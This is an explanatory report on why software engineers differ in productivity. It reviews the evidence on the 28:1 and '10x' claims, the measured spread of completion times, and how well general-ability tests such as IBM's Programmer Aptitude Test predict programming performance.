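# Accumulated Knowledge and General Ability in Software Engineering Productivity

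## The question and its terms

Software engineers differ in how much useful work they get done, even in the same job at the same company. One broad explanation is general mental ability, the capacity to reason and learn across many kinds of problems. A competing explanation is what engineers have learned: programming, the system they work on, the people they work with, and a sense of which work is worth doing. Their effects are hard to separate, partly because people with more general ability tend to learn faster.

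Suppose a company gives the same bug to two engineers. About once a month, the company's billing system charges a few customers twice, and nobody knows why. The newcomer joined on Monday and is exceptionally bright. She reads unfamiliar code quickly, keeps a long chain of causes in mind and thinks of explanations that others miss. The veteran is an average engineer who has spent five years in this codebase, the source code behind the company's product. He remembers that a nightly job retries failed payments, that a colleague patched it in a hurry two years ago, and that one large customer relies on the odd way it rounds amounts.

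If the fault lies in the nightly job, the veteran may find it before lunch, while the newcomer is still working out which parts of the system handle money. But if the company replaced its database last week and the fault comes from how the new one handles two simultaneous requests, little of what the veteran remembers will help. His habits might even slow him down, and the newcomer could well find the fault first. Sonnentag, Niessen and Volmer, in *Expertise in Software Design*, use a distinction between routine expertise, which gives superior performance on familiar tasks, and adaptive expertise, which lets a person apply knowledge to new ones. They suggest that long routine practice can make a new method harder to learn.

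Even after finding the fault, the newcomer may write an elegant repair that breaks the rounding on which the large customer relies. The comparison also changes with time, because a year from now she will know the billing system too, perhaps better than most people would after a year. If she then outperforms the veteran on every bug, part of the effect of her ability will have come through the knowledge it helped her gain, and it is not obvious how to divide the credit between the two. Statisticians call this mediation, meaning that one cause acts through another.

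### Productivity and the work it covers

Productivity is output divided by the effort spent on it. *Defining Productivity in Software Engineering* (Wagner and Deissenboeck, 2019) finds rough agreement on this definition across disciplines, but notes that in software only the effort is easy to measure. A company can count hours, but it has no natural unit for what those hours produced. Counting lines of code makes programs in different languages hard to compare and rewards verbose code. Function points, which Albrecht introduced in 1979, measure how much functionality a system offers, regardless of the size of its code, but they give little indication of whether anyone needed that functionality.

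Wagner and Deissenboeck define output as the software's value to its users, given its intended purpose. They divide productivity into effectiveness and efficiency. Effectiveness depends on whether the team built all the features that were needed, and no others, to the right quality. Efficiency compares the effort the team spent with the effort that well-trained people in a supportive workplace would have needed. A team that quickly builds something useless is not effective, so it is not productive. Productivity also differs from profitability, which can change with prices even when everyone works as before. It differs from speed of delivery too, because a company may release a feature sooner by spending more effort on it.

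Experimenters usually avoid having to measure output by fixing it in advance. They give everyone the same task, set a standard for an acceptable result and time people. An engineer who finishes in two hours is then twice as productive on that task as a colleague who needs four. This makes comparison simple, but it assumes that the task was worth doing, which someone has to decide in ordinary work.

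The work starts with deciding what to build. In this stage, which Sonnentag and colleagues call requirements analysis, engineers establish what demands the software should meet, ideally with its future users. In design, they decide which functions the system will perform and how its main parts fit together. They then turn the design into code (programming), look for errors (testing) and remove them (debugging). In most companies, a colleague also reviews each change before it enters the shared codebase. The team then releases the software to users and operates it, which means monitoring the running system and responding when it fails.

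These stages seldom happen in strict order. Users often cannot state everything they want in advance, so engineers revise the requirements after they have designed or built something. Successful software also keeps changing for as long as people use it, and most changes are to code that other people wrote. Professionals do nearly all of this in teams, so they spend a good part of the working day explaining things, asking questions and reaching agreement. Writing code twice as fast shortens one of the stages, and how much time that saves overall depends on the others.

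### Ability, knowledge and experience

General ability is what tests of reasoning and learning have in common across many kinds of problem. It is also called general mental ability, general intelligence or, among psychologists, g. The 1997 editorial *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, which 52 professors signed, describes it as a "very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly, and is "not merely book learning". *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines human intelligence more tightly, as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes.

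The word "novel" separates intelligence from achievement, which is the knowledge and skill someone has gained in a particular field through instruction or practice. A bar examination measures achievement because the candidates have studied for it, and a programming test given to programmers does much the same. The word "maximal" separates what a person can do at best from what the person usually does. A very able engineer who is bored or spends most of the day in meetings may produce little, even though her ability has not changed and would still show on a test.

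Psychologists infer general ability, or g, from the fact that people who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial, numerical and memory tests. The term g stands for whatever accounts for that overlap. As Gignac and Szodorai stress, nobody can observe g by studying one person alone, because it appears only in differences between people.

An older distinction cuts across this one. In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that adult mental capacity is of two kinds, fluid and crystallised. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reproduces the original definitions. Fluid ability is a "purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", whether the material is new or old. Crystallised ability consists of long-established habits of discrimination in a particular field, which fluid ability first built up but which no longer require fresh insight. Brown concludes from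 their letters that Cattell took much of the idea from Donald Hebb, who studied patients with brain injuries. Put simply, fluid ability is reasoning about the new, as the newcomer does when puzzling out the database, and crystallised ability is what a person has learned, which the veteran uses to recognise an old failure at sight.

Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, explain that the theory predicts both fluid and crystallised ability will grow during childhood. From young adulthood, fluid ability declines, while crystallised ability holds steady or keeps growing. According to the theory's "investment" hypothesis, children need fluid ability to accumulate crystallised ability, which is another case of mediation. Opponents reply that fluid ability is in practice almost impossible to distinguish from g, and that crystallised scores then add little to explaining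 how people differ in cognitive performance.

That objection matters less for engineers than it might seem. General tests of crystallised ability, such as vocabulary tests, draw mostly on schooling. They don't cover professional knowledge such as how a particular company retries a failed payment. This report therefore uses a wider term, "accumulated knowledge", for everything useful to the work that a person has learned, whether or not they can put it into words. It includes the rules of a programming language, the standard ways of structuring a program, and the unease an experienced engineer feels about a design before she can say what is wrong with it.

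Some accumulated knowledge is local, meaning it is useful only in one codebase, team, company or customer base. If the veteran left, he could still use his general knowledge of databases, but what he knows about the nightly job would be no use to his next employer. A good manual might record all of this local knowledge, though a new engineer would still have to find the manual, read it and work out which pages were out of date.

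In this report, experience means time spent doing the work, and expertise means reliably high performance in it, whatever the source. People often conflate the two. Sonnentag and colleagues observe that most researchers would accept a definition of expertise as outstanding performance, yet most of their studies have counted years of experience instead. This does little harm with beginners, since a third-year student almost certainly programs better than a first-year one, but with professionals it assumes that more experience brings better performance, which is what needs to be shown. Gignac and Szodorai define expertise as mastery of a body of knowledge that a person acquires through extensive practice. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it would settle by definition how much of high performance comes from learning.

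Judgement is the hardest of these terms to define. It is skill at deciding what to do, and whether a result is good enough, when no rule or test settles the matter. Software work involves many such decisions because many design tasks are what psychologists call ill-defined problems. The specification is incomplete, the designer has to fill it in along the way, and there is no single correct solution. Two good engineers could disagree about whether the repair to the billing system should preserve the odd rounding, and about whether to release it today or after a week of testing.

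An intelligence test should not be used to measure judgement. According to Gignac and Szodorai, a valid test needs objective scoring, with widely agreed answers, whereas judgement applies to questions that have no agreed answers. Able people may still have better judgement, but they may also need years of seeing their own decisions go wrong before they have any. The definition allows for both possibilities and does not treat seniority as proof of either.

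### Three questions that people run together

Why do some working engineers produce more than others? What would raise a particular engineer's output? What would an AI system need in order to do the work? People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

A cause that affects all engineers equally can be indispensable to their work and still explain none of the differences among them. Ward (2023), in *Explaining Individual Differences*, gives the example of sunlight. Ultraviolet radiation damages skin, but the total amount the sun emits is the same for everyone, so it cannot explain why some people have more damage than others. Differences in exposure, skin pigment and sunscreen use can explain it. Similarly, in a company that hires only people with very similar test scores, reasoning ability might account for little of the difference in productivity between engineers,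 even though none of them could do the job without it.

Ward does not regard this as a full account of what it takes to explain variation, and proposes looking for causes that one could change to shrink the spread in a population. If every engineer in the company were given the veteran's knowledge of the system and their outputs moved closer together, local knowledge would explain part of the gap, at least in that company. The result might differ at a start-up with a three-week-old codebase.

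Differences between people don't necessarily show how to raise one person's output, because patterns across people can reverse within a person. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, cite the familiar example that people who respond faster on mental tasks are often also more accurate, yet each person makes more mistakes when trying to go faster. A manager who noticed that the best engineers work quickly and told the rest to hurry would be mistaking a pattern across people for one within a person.

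Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make a related point about intelligence. They argue that "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" compares Einstein with some other, less intelligent person, though it sounds like a statement about a cause within Einstein. By the same reasoning, a correlation between engineers' test scores and their output would not show what goes on in any one engineer's head, or what would happen if her ability rose. Some improvements could also raise everyone's output without changing the differences between engineers, such as faster computers for the whole team.

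For AI systems, the question is what the work requires, so the things all engineers share become relevant again. Every engineer at the company can ask a colleague what a customer meant, and remembers last month's failed release. These things need not explain much about why one engineer outperforms another, but they matter here because an AI system might lack both.

An AI system's mixture of strengths can also be unlike any person's. A forum essay from early 2025, *Knowledge, reasoning and superintelligence*, extends Cattell's distinction to machines. It defines crystallised intelligence as the performance a system reaches with very little computation, such as a single pass through a trained neural network, and fluid intelligence as the improvement it gains when it can use its full capacity to think a problem through. The essay contrasts two deliberately unrealistic systems. One reasons about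 as well as the language models of early 2025 but has the knowledge of a civilisation several hundred years ahead. The other is a "naive genius" with an IQ of perhaps 300 that knows only what the world knew in the year 600.

The bright newcomer is neither of these, because she has years of schooling and programming experience and lacks mainly local knowledge. A language model trained on a great deal of public code is in some ways a more extreme case. It may have more general programming knowledge than any living engineer, but it starts with no knowledge of a company's private system beyond what it can read there or has kept from earlier sessions.

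Forecasts of how much AI will speed up software development depend on which of these is scarce. If reasoning ability is the main limit on what engineers produce, a model that reasons better should bring large gains soon after it becomes available. If the limit is local knowledge or judgement, the gains will also depend on how quickly a system can acquire that knowledge or judgement, and on whether it can do so just by reading the code.

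## How much programmers differ in output

The more engineers differ in output, the more ability or knowledge has to explain. The best-known figure for that difference, 28 to 1, was a by-product of a 1966 experiment on whether programmers work faster "online", at a terminal connected to the computer, or "offline", handing in a program and waiting for the result. Eugene Grant and Harold Sackman, of the System Development Corporation in California, had 12 experienced professionals each write and debug two programs, one to evaluate algebraic expressions and one to find the way through a 20-by-20 maze. Each programmer debugged one program online and the other offline, with a two-hour wait for every offline run.

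On the algebra program, the slowest programmer needed 170 hours of debugging and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Grant and Sackman wrote that such individual differences overshadowed the effect they had set out to measure, and people remember the study for these differences.

Dickey (1981), in *Programmer Variability*, pointed out that the ratio partly reflected differences in equipment and language. The 170-hour programmer worked offline in a low-level language, while the 6-hour programmer worked online in JTS, a high-level language. Dickey also noted that one participant had learned JTS just for the experiment, and that one of the two groups had 4.6 times as much experience of online work as the other. He looked only at the eight programmers who already knew JTS, adjusted for the other differences, and put the range due to the programmers themselves at 5 to 1.

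Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed the same raw data on 12 people, making smaller corrections than Dickey did. When he separated the online group from the offline group, the largest ratio fell from 28:1 to 14:1. When he also left out the three people who had used the low-level language, it fell to 9.5:1. He concedes that choosing the harder language could count as a difference between programmers, but he doubts that most programmers would call it the same task. Dickey's lower figure of 5:1 probably reflects his stricter selection.

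These corrections never became as well known as the original number. The full data appeared in a little-known journal, while the widely read 1968 summary gave only the extremes. Dickey traced the figure from the summary to a NATO conference on software engineering the same year, then to trade magazines, and then to textbooks.

### The dispute over "10x"

Over time, the 28 to 1 figure gave way to the rounder claim that some programmers are ten times as productive as others. Its best-known defender is Steve McConnell, who wrote the programming handbook *Code Complete*. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, he calls the tenfold difference "one of the most replicated results in software engineering research". He accepts that the Grant and Sackman study had flaws, but says that more than a tenfold gap remains after allowing for them, and he cites eight later publications as confirmation.

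Laurent Bossavit, a French consultant and former developer, looked those publications up. In *Fact and folklore in software engineering* (2010), he objected that some reported no study of their own and that others did not show what McConnell took from them. He also argued that when scientists accept a fact, they stop introducing it with "numerous studies have shown" and start building on it. Forty years after the experiment, people still introduced the tenfold difference with that phrase, and nobody had used the finding to develop, say, a reliable way of hiring the better programmers. Bossavit did not deny that differences of this size might exist, but he objected that nobody had demonstrated them.

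In *Origins of 10X*, McConnell replied to Bossavit citation by citation. A 1987 article by David Card showed productivity varying by a factor of 8.8 on large projects and 21.6 on small ones. In a 1985 study by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, among programmers who finished, the best was 5.6 times as fast as the worst. About a tenth never finished, which McConnell says makes the gap "essentially infinite". Barry Boehm's cost-estimation model, fitted to records of past projects, implied that teams with the most capable programmers were about 4 times as productive as teams with the least capable. McConnell added that Bossavit had not produced any study with contrary findings.

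Bossavit has since disowned the essay in favour of a book, *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. In *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?*, Guzdial quotes its conclusion that the claim is "not even wrong" and that people should dissolve the question instead of answering it.

McConnell is right that studies keep finding large gaps between the best and worst programmers, but his list of eight publications contains fewer than eight independent studies. One reanalyses the data behind another, and a third summarises earlier studies, with 28 to 1 among its figures. A bigger problem is that nearly all his individual figures compare the best programmer with the worst, while the popular version of the claim compares the best with the average, which is a much stronger claim. If the best programmer is ten times as productive as the worst, and the typical programmer is the same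 factor away from each, the best is only about three times as productive as the typical one. Bossavit's wish to drop the question goes too far, because there are better ways to measure the spread.

### Measures that do not depend on the extremes

The ratio of the best programmer's productivity to the worst's depends heavily on how many people take the test. Each new participant raises the ratio if they fall outside the current extremes and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Jørgensen (2023), in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, illustrates this with a population whose spread is typical of his data. If you pick five developers from it at random, you should expect the best to be about 4 times as productive as the worst. With thirty, you should expect about 9 times. By the same arithmetic, 500 developers from the same population would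 give a ratio of more than 20 to 1.

The ratio is also sensitive to the slowest programmers, because completion times have a lower limit but no upper one. One person who gets stuck can double the ratio, and the experimenter must also decide how to count people who never finish. In a 1981 study by Bill Curtis that Coding Horror's *Skill Disparities in Programming* describes, 6 of 60 professionals failed to complete a debugging task that he considered simple, and he excluded them. McConnell, as we saw, would count them as infinitely slow. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but they produce different ratios.

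Prechelt recommends splitting the group into a slower and a faster half and dividing the median time of the slower half by that of the faster half. This is the same as dividing the 75th percentile of the times by the 25th, and a single very slow time hardly affects it. The ratio measures how much longer an ordinary slow programmer takes than an ordinary fast one, which a manager might want to know. He also compares the medians of the slowest and fastest quarters.

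The 90th-to-10th percentile ratio compares engineers further from the middle. It divides the output of someone more productive than nine in ten colleagues by that of someone more productive than only one in ten. A third measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A value of 0.5 means that people typically differ from the average by about half of it. Extreme cases still affect this measure, but it doesn't rise steadily as the group grows.

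In Grant and Sackman's own data, the size of the difference between programmers depends heavily on how it is measured. The last three columns treat the online and offline groups separately and show the larger of the two spreads.

| Work | Slowest to fastest, as published | Slowest to fastest, groups kept apart | Slowest quarter to fastest quarter | Slower half to faster half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
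| Coding, algebra | 16 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Coding, maze | 25 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Debugging, algebra | 28 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Debugging, maze | 26 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

These groups had only six people each, so even the better measures are shaky here.

### Larger data sets

Prechelt complained that after thirty years everyone was still quoting the same 12 programmers, so he collected work times from other experiments. His data cover 61 tasks and 614 people, grouped so that everyone in a group did the same task under roughly the same conditions. Some wrote programs, while others modified, tested, reviewed or only had to understand existing ones.

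Programmers differed much less than commonly believed. The slowest quarter typically took 2 to 3 times as long as the fastest quarter, and the slower half about twice as long as the faster half. The standard deviation of completion times was typically about half the mean. Times varied more for writing programs than for modifying or understanding them. They varied least for reviews, probably because reviewers can stop at almost any point, so weaker ones miss more faults instead of taking longer.

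In many of these experiments people could hand in incomplete or wrong work, so some of the fast times only reflect poor work. Most participants were also computer science students, who differ less from one another than working programmers do, so Prechelt suspects that his figures somewhat understate the differences between programmers. Even so, a factor of two is large compared with what researchers usually find when they test a tool or a method. After Prechelt corrected for chance, only half the experiments showed an effect on average work time of more than 14%.

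DeMarco and Lister avoided the problem with students by giving the same task to 166 professional developers from 35 organisations, who worked at their own desks amid the usual interruptions. According to Prechelt, the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. McConnell took his 5.6 to 1 ratio and his infinite gap from the same study. The study supports all three figures, but only 1.9 describes ordinary developers.

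Jørgensen's measurements are the most careful. He reanalysed four data sets covering 21 tasks. Within each set, software developers, nearly all of them professionals, had individually completed the same tasks. In the first, 20 experienced Norwegian consultants made five changes to an existing web system, each of which took 4 to 12 hours on average. In the second, 494 people wrote ten programs for a training course. In the third, 100 developers from two Eastern European outsourcing companies did five short tasks. In the fourth, 16 developers with good references each built the same small web application, which took 41 hours on average. Unlike many of Prechelt's experimenters, those who ran these studies required acceptable quality, either sending faulty work back for correction or, in the third set, excluding it.

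On average, the top half of developers in Jørgensen's sets were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half, and the developer at the 90th percentile was 3.98 times as productive as the one at the 10th. The mean coefficient of variation was 0.55. (The first two numbers are averages over the 16 tasks outside the third set. Averaging all 21 would give 2.27 and 3.61.)

The ratio of 4 to 1 differs from Prechelt's 2 to 1 mostly because the two use different measures. In a population where the 90th percentile is four times the 10th, the 75th is only about twice the 25th. Prechelt's pool, DeMarco and Lister's offices and Jørgensen's four sets therefore agree fairly well, despite coming from different decades and countries. The true spread on tasks like these is unlikely to be very different.

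The spread in output varies with the people and the task. In the third set, only 15 of the 100 developers completed the hardest task acceptably. With the other 85 excluded, speeds barely differed, and the 90th-to-10th percentile ratio was 1.26. The 16 developers building the web application varied more than most groups even though the researchers had hired them carefully, which Jørgensen attributes to the complexity of the work. A company with strict hiring and routine work should therefore expect a narrower spread than one with looser hiring and harder work.

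### Is it the best or the worst who stand out?

All 21 distributions were right-skewed, meaning most developers cluster towards the low end of productivity and a long tail stretches towards the high end. That seems to contradict the earlier experiments, where the long tail consisted of very slow people, and even another analysis of the same 494 people. Nichols (2020) concluded in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, a summary of his paper from the year before, that most of the differences came from a few very poor performances and not from exceptionally good ones.

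Both descriptions are correct. Suppose three engineers take one, two and four hours to do the same task. The slowest is two hours behind the middle one, while the fastest is only one hour ahead. But in an eight-hour day of such tasks they would finish eight, four and two, so the fastest would be four tasks ahead of the middle engineer and the slowest only two behind. Jørgensen concludes that a client who needs one job done should worry most about accidentally hiring a very slow developer, while a company that pays annual salaries has more to gain from finding a very fast one.

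In Jørgensen's data, the top fifth of developers would produce about 40% of the output if everyone worked the same hours. That is half the share implied by the popular rule that 20% of people do 80% of the work.

### The same person on different tasks

Some of the measured difference between programmers does not persist from one task to the next. A programmer who finishes first on one task may finish in the middle on the next, perhaps because she misread the instructions or spent an hour chasing the wrong bug. An experiment with only one task cannot separate this variation from lasting differences between people.

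In the first two of Jørgensen's sets everyone did several tasks, so he could separate differences between people from variation within the same person. After he took logarithms of productivity and adjusted for task difficulty, consistent differences between people accounted for 64% of the remaining variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the first set and 63% in the second. The rest was variation within the same person from task to task.

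Nichols studied the 494 programmers from the training course who used C and completed all ten exercises. He put the within-person part of the variation higher, at about half, which may be because he used relative effort and ranks instead of logarithms. On single exercises, the slowest person took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. Yet 482 of the 494 beat the average time at least once, and 415 were slower than average at least once. When he ranked everyone on each exercise, an average programmer's results typically ranged from the top quarter to the bottom quarter. After ten exercises, he could say with confidence only that the top 5% belonged in the top 20%.

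Both analyses treat the leftover variation as random, but some of it may be systematic. Each person did each exercise only once, so neither analysis can separate bad luck from a poor match between the person and the task. A programmer who had written a similar program the month before would finish that exercise early and the others in about average time. The early finish would be counted as noise, even though it came from accumulated knowledge that applied to only one task out of ten.

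The measured spread includes variation within each developer, which must be removed to estimate the lasting differences between developers. Because this within-person variation accounts for 36% of the variance, Jørgensen reduces his coefficient of variation of 0.55 by 36%, to 0.35. This reduction is too large because the coefficient of variation uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Multiplying 0.55 by the square root of the remaining 0.64, which is 0.8, gives the correct figure of about 0.44.

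If productivity is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. For nearly all of Jørgensen's tasks, the best fit was either the lognormal or one other distribution. If the 90th percentile is 3.98 times the 10th, it is therefore the square root of 3.98, or about 2.0, times the median. So on a given task, an engineer who does better than nine in ten colleagues works about twice as fast as the typical one.

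Removing the within-person variation leaves the lasting differences between engineers, which are 0.8 times as wide as the observed ones on the logarithmic scale. Over many tasks, the engineer at the 90th percentile therefore produces about 1.7 times as much as the median engineer (2.0 to the power of 0.8), rather than 2.0 times, and the 90th-to-10th percentile ratio falls from 4 to about 3. The engineer at the 99th percentile would produce roughly 2.7 times as much as the median.

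The same curve helps explain why the "10x" dispute has lasted so long. On a single task, someone near the top 2% would be ten times as fast as someone near the bottom 2%, so anyone who has watched enough programmers has probably seen such a gap. But a developer who was consistently ten times as productive as the typical one would be more than five standard deviations above the middle. The curve is unreliable that far out, but such people must be very rare in work of this kind.

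### Records from real workplaces

These results all come from tasks that lasted from a few minutes to about a week. The main evidence from ordinary work over a longer period is a 2012 study by G. E. Bryan, which Jørgensen summarises. Over 12 years, almost 200 programmers worked on the same application in the same company. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one programmer completed 8.3%.

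Output is far more unequal in these numbers than in the experiments. Programmers in the top quarter completed, on average, about ten times as many tasks as the rest, and the top programmer completed about 16 times the overall average. If output were spread as it is in the worked example before any noise is removed, the top quarter would have done about 45% of the work.

The 77% is not a reliable measure of productivity, because it describes output without accounting for the hours spent on the tasks. Jørgensen notes that some of the programmers did not work on the system full time. Some presumably also joined or left during the 12 years, and someone who stayed throughout would have completed more tasks than an equally fast colleague who left after two years. Tasks also differ in size. One engineer may spend a month on a fault that nobody else could find while another closes thirty small requests,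 and Nichols expects the best programmers to get the more challenging work.

A much larger set of workplace records has similar weaknesses. In *No Silver Bullets*, Flournoy, Lee and Wu (2025) analysed how long 11,398 contributors in 216 organisations took to close tickets, which are records of bugs or other work. Their estimates imply that, within one organisation, a contributor near the slow end (the 90th percentile for time taken) took roughly five times as long as one near the fast end, after adjusting for factors such as how many days a week each wrote code. But each person's times varied so much from month to month that one month's figure, or even an average of several, was a poor predictor of the next.

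They warn against treating this as a ranking of developers. A ticket stays open while its owner waits for a colleague or works on something else. Some people get more bug reports than others. When two people solve a problem together, or a senior engineer teaches a junior one, often only one of them gets the credit. A very helpful engineer might look slow by this measure because she spends time helping her colleagues finish their work faster.

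Still, programmers may differ more in output in the workplace than in the laboratory. Someone who has worked on a system for eight years has advantages there that an experiment with an unfamiliar program removes. Jørgensen tried to check his results against practice by asking 74 skilled developers to imagine seven team members each completing the same ordinary programming task separately. On average, they expected the best to be 4.27 times as productive as the worst, close to what he had measured. This gives some support to his results for tasks of that kind, but the developers were only estimating, and their estimates offer little guidance on a whole year's work. The workplace records leave open whether programmers differ more over a year than over a day, but neither set can establish by how much.

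### What a timed task leaves out

Giving everyone the same small task makes the comparison fair, but it also removes several ways in which engineers can differ.

Brikman (2013), in *the 10x developer is not myth*, argues that counting closed tickets treats programming as manual labour and overlooks design. The same problem can be solved in many ways, and he says the best developers find solutions that would not occur to an average one. He compares them to Sherlock Holmes, whom ten average detectives could not replace. Brikman doesn't measure this difference, but Jørgensen describes a commercial web project that fits his argument. One developer delivered a good product in less than a week, while others took several weeks or even months on the same project. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it suggests that developers can differ more on larger jobs, where they have more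 choice of approach.

A program's design also affects people after the timed task ends. Two engineers may each finish in four hours with programs that pass the same tests, but if one program is tangled, whoever has to change it next year will have a harder job. Bossavit mentions the idea of programmers with negative productivity, who create more work for their colleagues than they contribute. He calls the idea folklore, and there is no good estimate of how common such programmers are. But an experiment in which everyone works alone could not detect them, because the lowest productivity it can record is zero.

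A timed experiment can rank programmers in the wrong order when some of the work shouldn't be done at all. A post on the blog of ACCU (2020), a programmers' association, gives the extreme case of someone who writes programs faster than anybody else, none of them any use to the client. Bossavit observes that an engineer who writes very little, because she has noticed that the team can do without a complicated feature, may seem unproductive while saving the others weeks of work.

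The same consideration may explain the most extreme claims. Guzdial cites Alan Eustace, then a vice-president at Google, who said that a top engineer is worth at least 300 times as much as an average one, and pointed out that a single person had started services such as Gmail. Guzdial reads this as a claim about value, not the amount of code. On that reading it doesn't contradict the factor of 1.7, but it isn't a measurement, and it is little evidence of how well the same person would choose next time.

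### From the spread to its causes

On well-defined tasks, lasting differences in speed are moderate, with programmers at the 90th percentile roughly three times as fast as those at the 10th. This ratio is consistent with almost any explanation of the differences. An engineer may be 1.7 times as fast as the median because she reasons better, knows the language better, or cares more about the result, and her completion time would be the same in each case.

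The shape of the distribution is only weak evidence of what causes the differences. Lognormal distributions tend to arise when many factors multiply one another. Jørgensen interprets his results as a sign that factors such as skill and motivation reinforce each other, so that having both is worth more than the sum of having each. But he warns that different mechanisms can produce the same shape. "Skill" could also consist of general ability, accumulated knowledge or any mixture of them. Developers with more years of experience were not faster in his data, which counts against the simplest form of the knowledge explanation, although years of experience are a crude measure of what someone knows.

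Guzdial objects that none of the studies in the "10x" dispute controlled for training or expertise, so they may have compared people who had programmed for decades with people who had just started. To find out how much of the variation in output comes from general ability, researchers have to measure that ability with a test that does not involve programming, then see how well the scores predict who works faster.

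## How far general ability predicts programming performance

Employers have been giving programmers reasoning tests since the 1950s, and psychologists have compared the scores with the same people's job performance. They report the result as a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and some measure of job performance. A coefficient of 0 means the scores predict performance no better than chance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

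Real coefficients lie well between 0 and 1. At 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above the mean, higher than about five people in six, will on average perform 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. If you pick two engineers at random, the one with the higher score will perform better about 60% of the time. At 0.5, this rises to about 67%. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variance in performance associated with the scores, which is 9% at 0.3 and 25% at 0.5.

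Over many well-defined tasks, an engineer at the 90th percentile of productivity is estimated to produce about 1.7 times as much as the median engineer. If ability correlates 0.3 with the logarithm of lasting productivity, engineers at the 90th percentile of ability should therefore produce about 1.2 times the median on average. With a correlation of 0.5, they should produce about 1.3 times the median. These figures are rough, because most validity studies used supervisors' ratings instead of measuring output.

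### The Programmer Aptitude Test

IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test, which IBM researchers McNamara and Hughes built in the 1950s, was for years the most popular test for programmers. Candidates continue number series, complete analogies between geometric figures and solve arithmetic problems, none of which requires any knowledge of programming. *IBM PAT answers*, a walk-through of the test, describes the second part as classical IQ-test analogies, with 40 questions in 20 minutes. Despite its name, the test is therefore close to a measure of general ability.

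*Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test* (Duvall, 1981) summarises the early studies. McNamara and Hughes found a correlation of 0.36 between test scores and managers' ratings of technical performance among 52 IBM programmers, and 0.44 for a revised version of the test among 41. At the Standard Oil Company the correlation with overall job performance was 0.31 among 161 programmers, and at Eastman Kodak it was 0.61 among 13. Weighted by sample size, these correlations average about 0.35. Other researchers studied two groups of more than 100 civil servants and measured performance on a simulated sample of programming work instead of using ratings. Combinations of test scores correlated 0.60 with performance in one group and 0.71 in the other.

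In 1980 Frank Schmidt, Ilene Gast-Rosenberg and John Hunter pooled the available studies of the test. They estimated that scores would correlate at about 0.73 with proficiency on the job and 0.91 with success in training if researchers could measure performance without error and observe all applicants, including those who were turned away. If 0.73 is right, general ability accounts for over half the variance in how well programmers work. But 0.73 is about twice the average correlation in the early studies, and the statistical corrections used to reach it are controversial.

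Schmidt, Hunter and two colleagues had already used a similar figure, 0.76, to estimate what the test was worth in money. Their formula multiplies the validity of the test, the average score of the people hired (in standard deviations above the average applicant), and the standard deviation of a worker's yearly output in dollars. To get the last number, they asked supervisors what an average programmer and one at the 85th percentile were each worth. The difference was about $10,400 a year. That was 55% of a salary, according to *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a chapter by a National Academies committee that reviewed this research in 1989.

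The federal government was hiring 618 programmers a year, who stayed for 9.69 years on average. If it hired the top-scoring half of applicants, those recruits would average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 618 by 9.69, $10,400, 0.76 and 0.8 gives roughly $38 million for one year's recruits. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) gives the saving over ten years as $376 million.

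That saving is relative to choosing programmers at random, which, as Hunter and Hunter admit in a footnote, employers rarely if ever do. The committee pointed out that an employer gains only the difference between the validity of the new procedure and that of the old one. For jobs filled through the public employment service, it put this difference at between 0.1 and 0.3. A difference in that range would reduce the $376 million to roughly $50 million to $150 million. The supervisors' dollar estimates are also doubtful, since *Estimates of the Dollar Value of Employee Output in Utility Analyses* (1992) found evidence of bias in such estimates of an average employee's worth. In *The Economic Impact of Job Selection Methods*, Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1986) measured the improvement in performance directly for most white-collar federal jobs. They concluded that ability testing would raise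 new recruits' output by 9.7%, a useful gain but much smaller than the dollar totals suggest.

### Why small studies settle little

Some studies found almost no relationship between test scores and job performance. Duvall followed 32 programmers who had taken the successor to IBM's test when they applied to a tax-processing company. Supervisors later rated each programmer on timeliness, technical ability, self-improvement, initiative and personal skills. Total test scores correlated only 0.13 with the summary rating, and scores on the figure problems correlated −0.14. Duvall concluded that the test was not a valid way to select programmers at this company, but warned that the small sample and other flaws might have hidden a relationship.

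The warning was justified, because with 32 people, an observed correlation of 0.13 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.46. The true correlation could be zero or as high as IBM's studies suggested. Even if it were 0.3, a researcher with a sample this size would find a statistically significant result less than 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, a researcher would need nearly 200 programmers. Few companies had that many, and samples like Duvall's were common. Tuseth (1979), in *Validation of a Selection Battery for Computer Programmers*, studied 38 programmers, and Edwards (1981), in *Concurrent Validation of the Computer Programmer Aptitude Battery*, studied 34.

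Small studies can also overstate the correlation. Among Eastman Kodak's 13 programmers, a correlation had to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If researchers were more likely to publish significant results than nonsignificant ones, the early average of 0.35 is somewhat too high.

Hunter and Hunter use an example to show how easily reviewers could misread such studies. They suppose that job interviews have a validity of 0.11 everywhere and that every study includes 68 people, the average they quote from a review of more than 1,500 studies. Chance alone would spread the observed correlations from about −0.25 to 0.47, and only 14% would be significant. A reviewer who took these differences to be real would conclude that interviews work in some companies and not in others, and might look for the reason.

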